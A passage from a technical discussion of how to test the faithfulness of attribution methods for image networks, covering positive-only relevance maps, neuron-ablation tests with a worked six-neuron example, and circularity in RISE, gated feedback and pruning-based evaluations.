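| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The best setting of relevance propagation also used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer and differed from Excitation Backprop only at the input. The result is the strongest for plain Excitation Backprop on any faithfulness test described here, but it assumes that the network uses the object named in the question. Questions about colour support this assumption because only the object itself shows its colour. Excitation Backprop scored slightly higher on those questions, at 0.82.

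Arras and colleagues argue that their results contradict the finding that positive-only maps barely depend on the target class, but the two tests measure different things. In their network, the question enters partway through the forward pass and changes the outputs of the hidden neurons. A positive-only map depends on those outputs, so it could highlight the cyan sphere even if the target class had no influence on the map's shape. An ordinary image classifier receives no question, and the target class enters only at the start of the backward pass. Comparing the maps for a right and a wrong answer to the same question would show how much the class itself matters.

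Another synthetic benchmark, FunnyBirds, applies the removal test without leaving holes in the images. Its birds are computer-generated, so it can redraw the same bird without its beak or wings.

### Switching off the selected neurons

Feedback CNN, STNet and LICNN select hidden neurons or connections, and the same kind of test can check their choices. It starts with the original network, with every feedback gate open, and switches off only the selected neurons. It then compares the drop in the class score with the drop from switching off equally many others. Suppose six neurons feed the class score:

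| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution weight | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to the score | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The score is 8. If a method selects neurons 1 and 2, switching them off lowers the score by 7. Switching off a random pair lowers it by 2.7 on average. Switching off neurons 3 and 4, which are just as active as the selected pair, lowers it by only 1. The comparison with equally active neurons matters because switching off strong signals disturbs the layers above, whatever those signals represent. Setting neurons to zero can create unusual patterns in those layers, much as black pixels do in a picture. Replacing each neuron's output with its average over many pictures disturbs them less.

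A rising score during gate optimisation cannot replace this test. The algorithm sets the gates to raise the score, so the increase shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the original network relied on the neurons that remain. With Feedback CNN, the score can rise even for a class that is absent from the picture. In a single layer, removing negative contributions can never lower the sum, so the score would rise even in a network with random weights.

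A method that selects neurons by their contributions can easily pass even the removal test. In the example, the drop of 7 is the sum of the two contributions that led to the selection. A harder test would compare the selected neurons with the same number of neurons chosen for the largest product of output and contribution weight, using a single ordinary backward pass. If switching those off lowers the score just as much, the search over gates has added nothing. Testing the selected neurons on new pictures of the same class would be harder still. It would extend the 2018 filter experiment, which examined what the neurons respond to, by measuring their effect on the score.

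Pixel methods can be circular in a similar way. RISE makes its maps by setting random parts of a picture to zero, and Petsiuk and colleagues then judge the maps by setting pixels to zero. Schinagl and colleagues go further and train a separate network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Their evidence is still stronger than a rising gated score, because the classifier stays unaltered and the trained network can make maps for new pictures. The network could learn to exploit the fill-in, so they remove whole regions during training and vary the grid that defines those regions.

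*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) presents the method closest to gate-based feedback that has a removal test. It prunes the network separately for each picture. In a ROAR test of eight methods on CIFAR-10, its maps and those of Grad-CAM identified important pixels significantly better than the others. The result supports pruning as a way to make maps, but ROAR removes only pixels and trains a new network, so it does not test whether the original network needed the neurons that pruning kept.
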